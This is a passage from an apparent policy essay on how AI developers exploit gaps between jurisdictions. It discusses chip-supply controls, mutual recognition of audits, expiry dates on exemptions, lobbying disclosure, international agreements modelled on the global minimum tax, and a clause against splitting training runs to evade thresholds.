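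A second point of control is the supply of advanced chips, which are scarce. A government could require anyone who buys or rents a very large number of them to follow safety rules. This would cover even developers that only use their models internally, because they need the chips too. The main weakness is that few governments could impose such a rule. The United States has the most power over the supply of advanced chips, so other countries would depend on American policy. The rule would also do little about chips that companies already own.

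#### Mutual recognition with a minimum standard

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts a safety assessment made under another's rules. United Nations University recommends this for core safety standards. It also recommends that developers be required to have a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained and tested a model, before they can sell it. Mutual recognition would reduce duplicate audits. For example, a developer that pays $2 million for an audit in each of three countries would save $4 million if one audit were enough.

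Developers may all choose the easiest auditor. If one of the three countries accepts a $200,000 paperwork check, every developer has a reason to be audited there. A minimum standard should therefore specify the tests, require auditors to be independent and give every participating government the right to see the results. Illinois already applies part of this idea in its clause on equivalent federal audits.

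The British banking study shows a limit to this remedy. The international Basel Accords already required banks to hold a minimum amount of capital. The leak appeared when Britain set higher requirements that foreign branches did not have to follow. A country that recognises other countries' rules would have the same difficulty if it wanted AI safety standards above the common minimum.

#### Expiry dates

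Legislatures can limit the carve-outs they grant, including exemptions, liability shields and bans on state laws, by setting an expiry date, so that the companies that benefit have to win another vote to keep them. A short period is especially useful for AI, since an exemption that was harmless for the models of 2026 might be harmful for those of 2029.

But legislators often renew temporary measures, as Congress did with its ban on internet access taxes and Virginia with its data centre exemption. Companies plan around an exemption and then argue, with some justification, that ending it would be unfair. Legislators could weaken that argument by publishing the conditions for renewal at the start and requiring an independent review before the vote. An expiry date doesn't stop a company from avoiding a law without being granted an exemption. Putting one on a safety law could even help companies,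 since they could wait for the duties to lapse.

#### Disclosure of lobbying

Federal law already requires quarterly lobbying reports that list the total spent and the subjects and bills involved. Companies do not have to disclose in them which side they took or what wording they proposed. OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the AI Act was far more informative, but it stayed private until TIME obtained it.

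A better rule would require companies to publish any amendment within a few days of proposing it to legislators, while the bill can still be changed. It should also cover trade groups, which asked for many of the changes to California's SB 53 on their members' behalf. The Campaign Legal Center also wants stronger rules on the sources of election money, because nonprofits can spend on elections without naming their donors. It argues that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for", but the November results make that claim harder to believe.

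Disclosure would make it easier to find out who asked for a carve-out, and researchers could compare companies' proposals with the final law instead of guessing at influence from total spending. Legislators could still grant a carve-out if they were willing to do so in public.

#### International agreement

A binding agreement could solve the problem in the game, because A and B would both prefer $10 billion to $4 billion. Some features of frontier AI would help with enforcing one, since there are few companies to watch and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors would still need to find out what a company was doing inside its data centres.

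The global minimum tax is one example of how to deal with countries that refuse to join an agreement. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals. If a tax haven charges less, other countries can collect the difference, so the company gains little by reporting its profits there. An AI agreement could similarly let its members test a model from a non-member before it goes on sale, and charge the developer for the work. But a powerful country could press the members for exemptions. In January 2026 the countries participating in the minimum tax exempted American multinationals from much of the system after pressure from the United States, where many of the largest multinationals are based.

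An AI agreement would face the same pressure, since American companies lead the field. Abiri describes international coordination on AI so far as toothless declarations of principle, and in February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign even the Paris AI summit's declaration. A smaller agreement between the EU and a few American states or allied countries is more likely, similar to the clubs that Lancieri and colleagues expect. It could begin with incident reports, which are easy to share and useful to every member.

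#### The gap that remains

None of the five remedies does much about reclassification, one of the cheapest forms of arbitrage. American tax law has a partial answer, because courts can disregard a transaction that does not meaningfully change a company's economic position and has no substantial purpose apart from saving tax. An AI safety law could include a similar clause, so that a developer would gain nothing by splitting a training run between two subsidiaries to keep each part below a threshold.

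A clause like this would make the law less predictable, which is what the executives complained about in June 2026. Regulators could reduce that problem by answering companies' questions in advance and publishing the answers. The clause should also not apply to real changes, such as training a smaller model to save money.
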